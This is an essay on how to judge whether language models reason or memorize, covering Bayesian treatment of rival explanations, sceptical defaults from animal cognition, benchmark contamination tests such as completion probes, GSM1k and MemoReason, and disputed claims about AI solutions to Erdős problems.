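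An incomplete list of explanations can still be useful if people have tried hard to extend it. Physicists have long trusted some theories they couldn't test, partly because years of effort had produced no alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, under five conditions, failing to find an alternative to a theory can raise its probability.

Call the theory H. The claim at stake is that H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The evidence is that scientists have looked for an alternative with considerable energy, for a long time, and found none. The proof connects the two through the number of alternatives that exist, which nobody knows. The conditions are:

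1. For someone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failed search would carry no further information about whether H is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that H is adequate.
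5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both possible, such that the smaller one makes H more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, a failed search more likely.

Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ the probability that H is adequate if there are i, dⱼ the probability of difficulty j, and fᵢⱼ the probability that the search fails given both. The probability that H is adequate and the search fails exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by

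½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over all difficulties j and all pairs of different numbers i and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if it is larger, neither can be positive. So no term falls below zero, and the fifth condition ensures that at least one is above it. A positive total means that the failed search supports H. The result survives the possibility of infinitely many alternatives, as long as one is not certain that there are infinitely many.

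An invented example shows how much the support can vary. Suppose there are either no alternatives or five, with equal probability, and that H has a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 20% chance if there are five. Before the search, H's overall chance of being adequate is 55%. If the problem is easy enough that the search would miss all five alternatives only 30% of the time, a failed search raises that chance to about 74%. If the problem is so hard that the search would miss them 90% of the time, a failed search raises it only to about 57%.

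Dawid and his colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a failed search may be better evidence that the problem is too hard than that the theory is right. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the second condition and proves a more general theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that theories can gain support without observations in their own domain. Tushar Menon has argued that the support is significant only if the starting probabilities are contrived. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the probabilities needed are plausible in a successful research field.

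The argument requires that a long search for other explanations has failed. Language models don't meet this condition, because researchers have already proposed extrapolation and heuristics as explanations besides copying and reasoning. Ruling out copying therefore doesn't leave reasoning as the only explanation.

The failure of other explanations supports a broad claim better than a specific one. Dawid and his colleagues note that before the Higgs boson was discovered, physicists were confident in the general mechanism without particularly trusting any one model of it. Similarly, nobody has found a workable account of how a machine could add random lists of twenty numbers by looking up stored totals. This is good support for the claim that a machine that adds such lists computes something, but it leaves open which computation the machine performs.

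### A worked example

Probabilities can show how much the failure of one explanation supports each of the others. The figures here are invented. Suppose someone considers three explanations of how a model does bakery sums with five-digit numbers: it recalls memorized answers (probability 0.5), it follows a general procedure for addition (0.2), or it relies on heuristics, rules that work only on some sums (0.3).

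The model then gets nearly all of twenty newly written sums right. If it relied on memorized answers, the chance of this would be 0.05, against 0.9 for a general procedure and 0.7 for heuristics. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each account is its old probability times the chance it gave the result, divided by the total for all three:

- memorized answers: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- general procedure: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
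- heuristics: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The total is 0.415, so the new probabilities are about 0.06 for memorization, 0.43 for a general procedure and 0.51 for heuristics. The probability of a general procedure has more than doubled, so an admirer is right to feel encouraged. But heuristics gained almost as much and are still the most probable explanation, because the two shared the probability that memorization lost.

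Leaving heuristics off the list would raise the probability of a general procedure from 0.43 to 0.88. Both figures use the same result and the same five-to-two proportion of memorization to a general procedure, so the whole difference comes from the omission.

To tell the two remaining explanations apart, the tester needs a question for which they predict different results. Suppose the next twenty sums are in base 9, and the model's chance of getting each one right is 0.02 if it memorized answers, 0.8 if it uses a general procedure and 0.2 if it uses heuristics.

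| Evidence | Memorized answers | General procedure | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Success on new sums | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Then success in base 9 | 0.003 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Or failure in base 9 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Or failure in base 9, with an auxiliary factor | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The strength of a result as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. The result on the new sums favored a general procedure over heuristics by a ratio of only about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7). Success in base 9 would favor a general procedure by a ratio of 4, and failure would favor heuristics by the same ratio.

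The last row includes an auxiliary factor, something other than the ability under test that lowers the score, such as a limit on the length of the answer. If this factor cuts the general procedure's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4, failure is much less informative, and the probability that the model uses the general procedure is 0.36 after a failure instead of 0.16. But a success under the same conditions would also be weaker evidence, raising that probability to only 0.63 instead of 0.77. Someone who mentions the answer limit only after a failure, and claims 0.77 after a success, is assuming a different chance of success in each case.

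### Leaving room for the unknown

The probabilities of the three accounts in the example add up to 1, which implies that no other explanation is possible. To avoid this, we can add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the named explanations is right, give it a probability of, say, 0.1, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.

The difficulty is saying how likely the model would be to succeed if the catch-all were true. In principle the answer is an average over all the explanations that nobody has named:

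P(result | catch-all) = Σ P(result | Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | catch-all)

Nobody can compute this, because that would require a list of the Aᵢ and a prediction from each. The general procedure would have a final probability of 0.77, as before, if the unnamed explanations made both successes impossible, and 0.48 if they made both certain. Whatever the unnamed explanations predict, the general procedure ends up about 3.4 times as probable as heuristics, so a tester can report that ratio with some confidence while remaining unsure how probable either explanation is.

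One explanation in the catch-all comes from *How LLMs Might Think*, in which Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association. Someone who was sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that poison was to blame and not the fish. Argument does not break this association, but it can be broken by meeting the smell many times without the sickness (extinction) or by attaching a reward or punishment to the response (counterconditioning).

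Gottlieb and his colleagues propose that a step in thought which responds only to these treatments, and never to reasons, is probably associative. They then consider the ways to change a language model's behavior. More training on text works like extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on other text. Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning.

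Conversation is the hard case for the view that models don't respond to reasons, because a model's answer can change when a user offers it something that looks like a reason. The three philosophers grant that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association. They still deny that the model responds to reasons, arguing that acting for a reason requires believing it, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, and that conversation doesn't change the weights.

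This last step is the weakest. People with severe amnesia can follow an argument while it lasts, even though they can't store new beliefs for long. When a model is told that the baker uses base 9 and switches its answer from 62 to 63, the change is in the direction the information supports, which is a large part of responding to a reason. Even so, the proposal is a serious candidate, and a list of memorization, heuristics and general procedures leaves it out.

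The proposal is also hard to add to the worked example. Gottlieb and his colleagues distinguish association from inference by what can change a step in thought, but they don't estimate how well an associative thinker would add in base 9. Anyone who lists the proposal separately has to supply that estimate and revise the average for whatever remains in the catch-all.

### Who has to prove what

Many people avoid such calculations by treating pattern matching as the default explanation of a model's behavior until someone proves otherwise. Ullman's strong presumption against theory of mind in GPT-3.5 was an example. The habit comes from animal psychology. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against attributing an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon.

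The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He was responding to cues that his owner gave without knowing it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses the case to warn against crediting AI systems with too much.

But Hans's critics also had evidence for their own explanation. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that the horse did well only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. This is what we would expect if Hans was responding to cues, but not if he was doing sums. Like a test in base 9, Pfungst's experiment was useful because the competing explanations predicted different results.

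Voudouris and his colleagues also give a case in which caution led researchers to the wrong conclusion. Researchers initially concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. In their studies, the experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work suggested that the container distracted them, and studies with other measures now indicate that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

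*Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) examines a stronger form of the default in research on chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that steals food will prefer food that its rival can't see. Most researchers explain this by "mindreading", meaning that the chimpanzee keeps track of what the rival sees. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues proposed that chimpanzees instead follow rules about observable behaviour, such as "if there is a clear line from its eyes to the food, it will defend the food". They called this the null hypothesis and held that until researchers refute it, there is no evidence of mindreading.

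Bausman and Halina object that statistics doesn't justify treating behaviour-reading as a null hypothesis. In an experiment, the null hypothesis is usually that chance differences between the groups account for the result. Researchers can estimate how large those differences are from the variation within each group. If they can't reject the null, they normally conclude that the experiment found nothing, not that the null is true. Behaviour-reading, however, is a rival account of how chimpanzees choose. Its defenders have also tended to work out the necessary rule after seeing the result, so their account did not predict it.

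That leaves simplicity as the reason for the privilege, and Bausman and Halina ask what kind of simplicity it is. In a parallel case from ecology, a theory that leaves out one cause has three adjustable quantities, while a rival that includes that cause has two. The contrast is sharper with language models. Levesque's Book A requires no grasp of arithmetic, so Morgan's standard favors it as the explanation of a correct sum, but it is far longer than the pamphlet that teaches addition. A collection of heuristics can also grow larger than the procedure it replaces.

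A better reason than simplicity for a sceptical default is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Bausman and Halina quote the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who compared choosing a null hypothesis to deciding how many judges must agree before a court convicts. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger of letting a guilty person go. It makes sense for a hospital to demand strong evidence before trusting a model to work out doses in unusual cases, because wrongly trusting it could kill patients, while wrongly distrusting it would lose some time.

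This justifies acting cautiously, which is different from believing that the model can't reason. Assuming that a model lacks an ability can also be the bigger risk, for example when people are checking whether it could break into computer networks.

Evidence provides a better reason for doubt. Language models learn from text by people who reason, so they would produce reasonable-sounding text whether or not they reasoned. Fluent working is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning in a model than in a child. People have also credited machines with minds on very little evidence since ELIZA. These facts justify assigning a low starting probability to the claim that a model reasons. Bausman and Halina accept that a hypothesis may have such an advantage over its rival, as long as its defenders base the advantage on evidence and not on a rule of method.

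A low starting probability changes as results come in, unlike a null hypothesis that people accept because nobody has refuted it. Suppose a sceptic gives the general procedure a starting probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2 and divides the rest between memorization and heuristics as before. After success on the new sums and in base 9, the probability is 0.22. Two more successes under changed rules, with the same chances under each explanation as the base 9 success, raise it to 0.53 and then 0.82. These figures assume that the extra tests are independent. A model that has picked up a trick for base 9 may well have the same trick for base 8, in which case passing both would be little more evidence than passing one.

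### "It only predicts the next token"

Another argument against reasoning in language models is that they only predict the next token, or only multiply matrices (tables of numbers), so there is no need to appeal to thought to explain what they do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for an argument of this kind. The debunking explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be the better explanation.

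The explanation "it predicts the next token" may not meet the first condition. People's actions can be explained in terms of nerve cells, but few conclude from this that nobody ever acts on a belief. Both explanations can be true because they describe the same events at different levels. Someone who thinks the levels exclude each other in a language model has to explain why they don't in a person.

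Describing a language model as trained to predict text also doesn't compete with the claim that it reasons, because a system could do some prediction tasks by reasoning. Grzankowski and his colleagues give the example of continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model could draw the inference or recall a famous sentence, and we can't tell which from the training objective.

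In the worked example, a model produces its answers by predicting tokens whether it recalls them, carries digits or uses heuristics. The statement "the model predicts tokens" is therefore equally probable under every hypothesis on the list. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so learning it changes none of the probabilities.

On the second condition, simplicity favors one explanation over another only when the two are otherwise equally good. The debunking explanation is simpler because it doesn't attribute beliefs or inferences to the model, but Grzankowski and his colleagues think it is close to empty. Whatever the model writes, one can say afterwards that it predicted those tokens. The claim that a model has a theory of mind, by contrast, predicts that it will succeed on other tasks that involve beliefs.

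They consider the reply that the token prediction account does predict that the model will make mistakes when someone slightly changes a familiar story. They answer that this prediction comes from the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching. That hypothesis does compete with reasoning as an explanation, and its predictions could turn out to be false. The word "only" in "it only predicts the next token" implies this hypothesis without stating it.

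The philosophers accept that some debunking explanations meet the first condition. If a model reports that it is in pain, its training on human descriptions of pain plausibly explains the whole report, and that explanation competes with the claim that the model feels something. Addition is different because copying the way people talk about sums will not produce the right total for a new sum, whereas people can describe a pain they don't have.

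The case for mental explanations is also limited. An explanation that predicts more isn't necessarily true, and it can be wrong in more ways. The claim that GPT-3.5 had a theory of mind predicted that the model would know what Mark believed about the cat he had moved himself, but the model got this wrong.

### Holding reasoning to the same conditions

Anyone who claims that a model reasons should have to meet both conditions too. The claim is compatible with the finding that a model learned to calculate slopes from documents that explain the method, but it competes with the add-one rule as an account of a particular answer, since a model that got 63 from that rule did not get it by carrying. The same model can still use the rule for some answers and reason its way to others. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recalled some of its answers to the riddles and worked out others, so it is better to ask which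 kinds of problem a model reasons about than whether the model as a whole reasons.

"It reasons" can also explain as little as "it predicts the next token". If every right answer is taken to show reasoning and every wrong one is called a slip, the claim fits any score. To be the better explanation, it has to specify which steps the model takes. The claim that a model adds column by column and carries when a column's total exceeds nine is specific enough to be proved wrong. It predicts correct totals even where the add-one rule gives wrong ones, and it predicts that many errors will come from missed carries.

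## Whether memorization has been ruled out

The argument from success assumes that the training data contained no copy or near copy of the questions a model got right. Anyone with the data could check this by searching it, but the companies behind the leading models keep it secret, so outsiders mostly have to infer what the data contains from how the model behaves.

| Method | What it requires | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
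|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for strings from the test | The training data | No |
| Give the model part of a test item and see if it supplies the rest | Access to the model | Yes |
| Compare scores on items from before and after the training cutoff | Dated items and a trustworthy cutoff date | Yes, if the company gives the date |
| Write a fresh twin of the test | Writers, money and secrecy | Yes |
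| Change the names or numbers in existing items | A way to work out the new answers | Yes |

### Searching the training text

Before training a model, developers often search the training text for test items. They cut each item into short overlapping strings of words, called n-grams, and remove any document that shares too many of them. With eight-word strings, the first from the bakery question is "A bakery sells 27 rolls in the morning", and the second starts at "bakery". This finds verbatim copies but misses near copies, such as the same problem about apples. Some developers also compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning. That catches more paraphrases, but someone still has to decide whether a similar text is a paraphrase or a different problem on the same subject.

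Finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't prove that the model benefited from them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Llemma models. Their published training data contained a few problems from GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, but this did not noticeably raise the models' scores on it. A model may also benefit without having seen the questions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL did suspiciously well on GSM8k but showed little sign of having been trained on the problems. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading leaked the correct working, which a search for the questions would not have found.

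### Asking a model to finish the question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by cutting problems short and letting the models continue. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, worked through a solution and reached the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, continued with a different question.

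The table gives the share of problems that each model finished exactly after reading the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

It is hard to see how Qwen could have finished partial questions from MATH-500 without having memorized much of the test, since mathematical skill doesn't help predict which number will come next in a question. But a test's age alone doesn't show whether a model has memorized it. MinervaMath dates from 2022, and Qwen could finish almost none of its questions.

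Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, nearly the same as the share it could complete. It could not have calculated those answers from the part of each problem it was given. It may have recalled the answers, or it may have recalled the full questions and then solved them, which would combine memory and reasoning. The test doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

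Completion tests can err in both directions. A model may remember a problem's answer but not its exact wording, so it fails the test even though the problem was in its training data. A model may also complete a text that it never memorized. *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. The sequence is surely in the training data, but a model that can count doesn't need to remember it.

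They propose comparing the model with one that trained on the same data minus the string in question. Call the first model's prediction error on the string L, and the lowest error that the second ever reaches L₀. The string is memorized only if L is below L₀, and the degree of memorization is

(L₀ − L) / L₀

If the error is 2 without the string and 0.5 with it, the score is 0.75. A model that can already count predicts the numbers just as well without that page, so it has nothing to memorize from it.

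This is a better definition, but applying it requires retraining the model each time, as does directly tracing an answer to a training document. The comparisons in the Qwen study are a rough substitute. Given the first 80% of each problem in LiveMathBench, which was too new for either model to have trained on, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the problems word for word. That is probably about the rate a model can reach by guessing. Given the same share of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 65.8% word for word.

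### What the Qwen result did to claims about training

Many researchers had been testing new forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen models with these same problems. Usually, a program gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes rewarded responses more probable. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, which was surprising because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The same training improved Llama only slightly.

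Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that much of the apparent gain was related to the prompt format. The untuned Qwen models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat layout, and training largely restored the performance they had without that layout. To test whether memorization explained the rest, the researchers generated arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, which the models could not have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on calculations of five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

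The researchers concluded that the gains from random rewards came from contamination, not from Qwen's mathematical strength. The evidence that contamination was responsible is good, but besides being unseen, the new problems differed from MATH-500 in that they involved only arithmetic and had answers that ran to many decimal places. Models almost never match such answers exactly, so the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gives partial credit for near misses. Either of these differences might make random rewards fail on the new problems.

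The proposed explanation for why training on random rewards improves MATH-500 scores also does not rule out memorization. The training algorithm limits how much one update can raise or lower a token's probability, in this case to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 at most. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it does not restrict the increase. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already considers very likely, which on MATH-500 includes many right answers. But the model could be that confident because it remembers an answer or because it is good at the problem.

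Either way, if the only evidence for a method is that it raises Qwen's score on MATH-500, nobody can tell whether it taught the model to reason or made it better at producing what it already knew. Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated tests and several families of models.

### Newer questions and fresh twins

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff takes little effort, but one year's competition problems may be harder than another's. Each AIME set in the Qwen study has only 30 problems, so a single problem accounts for more than three percentage points of the score. The stated cutoff may also apply only to the main body of training text, with developers later training the model on newer material. And a problem published after the cutoff may closely resemble an earlier one.

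Researchers can control for differences in difficulty by writing new problems to match an existing benchmark. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write new ones that took the same number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers didn't match. They also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8k, because models have more trouble with large numbers.

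Three tests compared the new problems with those in GSM8k. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, and 4.1 old ones in the same amount of time. Two models that predate GSM8k's public release did about equally well on both sets.

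In 2024 the worst models scored about eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral scored lower on them at nearly every size. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time showed little or no drop. With sets of this size and accuracy around 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than three points about one time in twenty, so a small drop in a single model means little, though a drop across a whole family is more convincing.

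The researchers then asked whether the models with the largest drops were also the most familiar with the old problems. They measured familiarity by the average log-probability per character that a model assigned to the GSM8k text. Familiarity and the size of the drop were only loosely related. The base version of one Mistral model had the lowest familiarity and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet both had similar drops. Developers can raise a score without leaking the test, for example by collecting training problems of the same kind or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

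Even the models with large drops had not merely stored answers. Phi-2's score fell by six points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have avoided large drops because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old set, or because their developers had kept the old set out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues thought the first explanation more likely because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have kept the old set out of only that model's training data.

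GSM1k gives strong evidence against copied answers, but the close match between its problems and the old ones limits what else it can rule out. If people can hardly tell the two sets apart, habits that work on the old problems will probably work on the new ones too. A model that had learned a few hundred templates for school problems would show no drop in score. A matched test also doesn't stay unseen for long. To test closed models, the researchers had to send their questions to the companies that run them, so they kept some problems in reserve in case those leaked.

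### Invented people and dates

GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in school problems. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did the same with ordinary prose. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, which models certainly know about, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made ten invented versions of each article by replacing the people, places, companies, dates and quantities.

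The replacements had to keep the passage coherent. If nine injured and five dead made fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in order, and people's ages had to be realistic. A language model drafted the questions, rules and invented names, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the questions and answers. The researchers also searched the web to check that the invented names did not belong to anyone.

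Some questions required arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another inference. Others served as a baseline and only asked for something the passage stated outright. As further controls, some questions had the same right answer after the replacements, and others asked for something the passage did not contain, so the model should have declined to answer.

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented passages when a reasoning question's answer had changed. The largest drop for a single kind of question was 15.7 points. When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, and questions without an answer showed no consistent pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions.

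Tighidet and colleagues also tested what they call the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. A model that did this would often give the real article's answer to a question about the invented one. The last column of the table shows how often wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the real article's answer.

| Model | Drop on reasoning questions (points) | Drop on stated facts (points) | Wrong answers that matched the real article |
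|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 8.1 | 9.3 | 1.0% |

The researchers conclude that familiarity helps models but that direct recall is not the main cause of their errors. Only six or seven of Claude's 325 errors on these questions repeated the real answer.

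The test is easier for the models than it sounds, because inventing every name in a passage leaves little to trigger the stored answer. A model would be more likely to fall back on that answer if the passage described a real company with altered dates. For several models, the researchers also replaced only some of the names and numbers, and accuracy was lowest when about half had changed. Counting repeated answers in these passages would test the hypothesis best, because memory and text conflict most directly there.

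The middle column shows that several models lost almost as much accuracy on questions that required only finding a stated fact, and OLMo lost more. So at least part of the drop seems to come from reading about unfamiliar things, which doesn't necessarily mean the models reasoned any less about them.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

Researchers could avoid these difficulties by asking questions that nobody has answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list at erdosproblems.com. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", in a post quoted by eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

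Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. The following month, Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney described the same work as "locating previously published solutions" in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

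The model searched for references, so this was not quite memorization either. The solutions did not need to be in its weights. Testers must also rule out lookup, since a model with web access can find an answer that its training data never contained. The search was still useful, because Erdős's problems are scattered over many disorganized sources and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that others had already solved.

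On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution by a language model to an Erdős problem that no person had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By 4 January, Barreto and a friend had a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one.

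Experts don't always agree on how to count such cases. A team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems listed as open. Quanta Magazine credits it with four new solutions and nine forgotten ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, gives five and eight. The survey also reports about 60 solutions in which people played no significant part and for which nobody has identified comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, someone found such work only afterwards. So earlier work turned up for roughly three in ten of the solutions that had at first seemed new.

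FrontierMath Erdős, the newest test of this kind, consists of 68 problems that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest, all open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) argues that a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned a solution, because none was known. That claim looks too strong after October 2025, since a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. But mathematicians have studied most of these 68 problems for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than it was for the obscure ones. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the official run, without internet access, and four other models solved none.

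### New questions can still be flawed

Suppose a tester writes a hundred new yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a proposed total for a base-9 sum is right. Whenever the proposed total is wrong, the tester has used the base-10 total. A model can then answer every question correctly without memorizing any of them or adding in base 9. It only has to add in base 10 and answer "no" if its total matches the proposed one, and "yes" otherwise.

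Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for clues of this kind in 19 multiple-choice tests of abilities such as causal, legal and spatial reasoning. For each test they trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answer from surface features of the question. Most of the classifiers used only which words or pairs of words appeared in it. Such a program can't follow an argument, so its successes show that the questions can be answered without doing so. The researchers scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

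κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

On a test with two equally common answers, a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of 0.6. Kappa was fairly high on some of the tests and near zero or negative on others. Language models scored about as well on the predictable tests as on the rest, so the predictable tests were not simply the easy ones.

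Whether language models use the same clues is less certain. The researchers compared 44 models' accuracy on questions the classifier got right with their accuracy on the rest. On several predictable tests, the models did better on the questions the classifier got right, which suggests that some of them rely on such clues. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Another reason for caution is that the classifiers had learned from other questions in the same test, with the answers supplied. A language model that had never seen the test would have to pick up the clue elsewhere, perhaps from similar tests or from examples in the prompt.

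New questions will contain the same clue to the answer as the old ones if their writers repeat the habit that created it. This is a particular risk when a new test is modeled on an old one, because its writers are trying to imitate the original.

### How new a question has to be

The bakery question can be more or less new to a model. It might have new names, new numbers, a new number base, or a rule for combining numbers that nobody has used before. Each change removes something the model could have retrieved but leaves other parts familiar.

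Research mathematics has the same gradations. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum proposed by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results, which can amount to legitimate research. They say that a particular solution is often hard to place, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked adjustment to an old method.

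AI solutions to Erdős problems cover much of this range. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of them solved obscure problems with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao thought earlier proofs of problem 281 might have influenced the model, but called its proof "rather different". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The disproof was not in the literature, though it used published ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

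If the disproof doesn't count as new because the model had read about its techniques, then people's solutions wouldn't count as new either. The fourteen people who solved school problems under a time limit for GSM1k had presumably spent years on such problems as children. Soon after the OpenAI result, Bloom and three other mathematicians used techniques related to the model's to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, and nobody would say that they had merely remembered the answer. People couldn't even read a question that used nothing they had learned, because they wouldn't know the words.

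Models have read far more than any person, so a question that is new to a student may not be new to a model. That is a reason to choose questions for models more carefully, but not to count all prior exposure against them. Exposure undermines a right answer as evidence only if it could have produced that answer without the ability being tested. For example, a model that had read the baker's total in base 9 could repeat it without doing the addition, but one that had only read how to carry would still have to work out the sum.

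## Whether failure shows that an ability is missing

The argument from failure assumes that a reasoner would get the base-9 bakery question right, but people who can add in base 9 may still get it wrong because they are tired or careless. A wrong answer is good evidence that an ability is missing only if nothing else is likely to have caused it.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word "knowledge" because it might seem to presuppose a human mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

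A test score can misrepresent a student's competence, because a student can do well by cheating or do badly by panicking despite being well prepared. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models mostly consider the first possibility, looking for hidden explanations of good scores but taking bad scores at face value. Some linguists have used the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers that conclusion premature.

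"Ideal conditions" must limit how much help a system gets, because with enough help any system could count as competent. Pen and paper are reasonable help in an arithmetic test, but a calculator is not, because it does the arithmetic. Success with help shows competence only if the model still has to do the work the test is meant to measure.

### Auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always shows that the ability is absent. They describe three auxiliary factors that can make a language model fail a test even when it has the ability.

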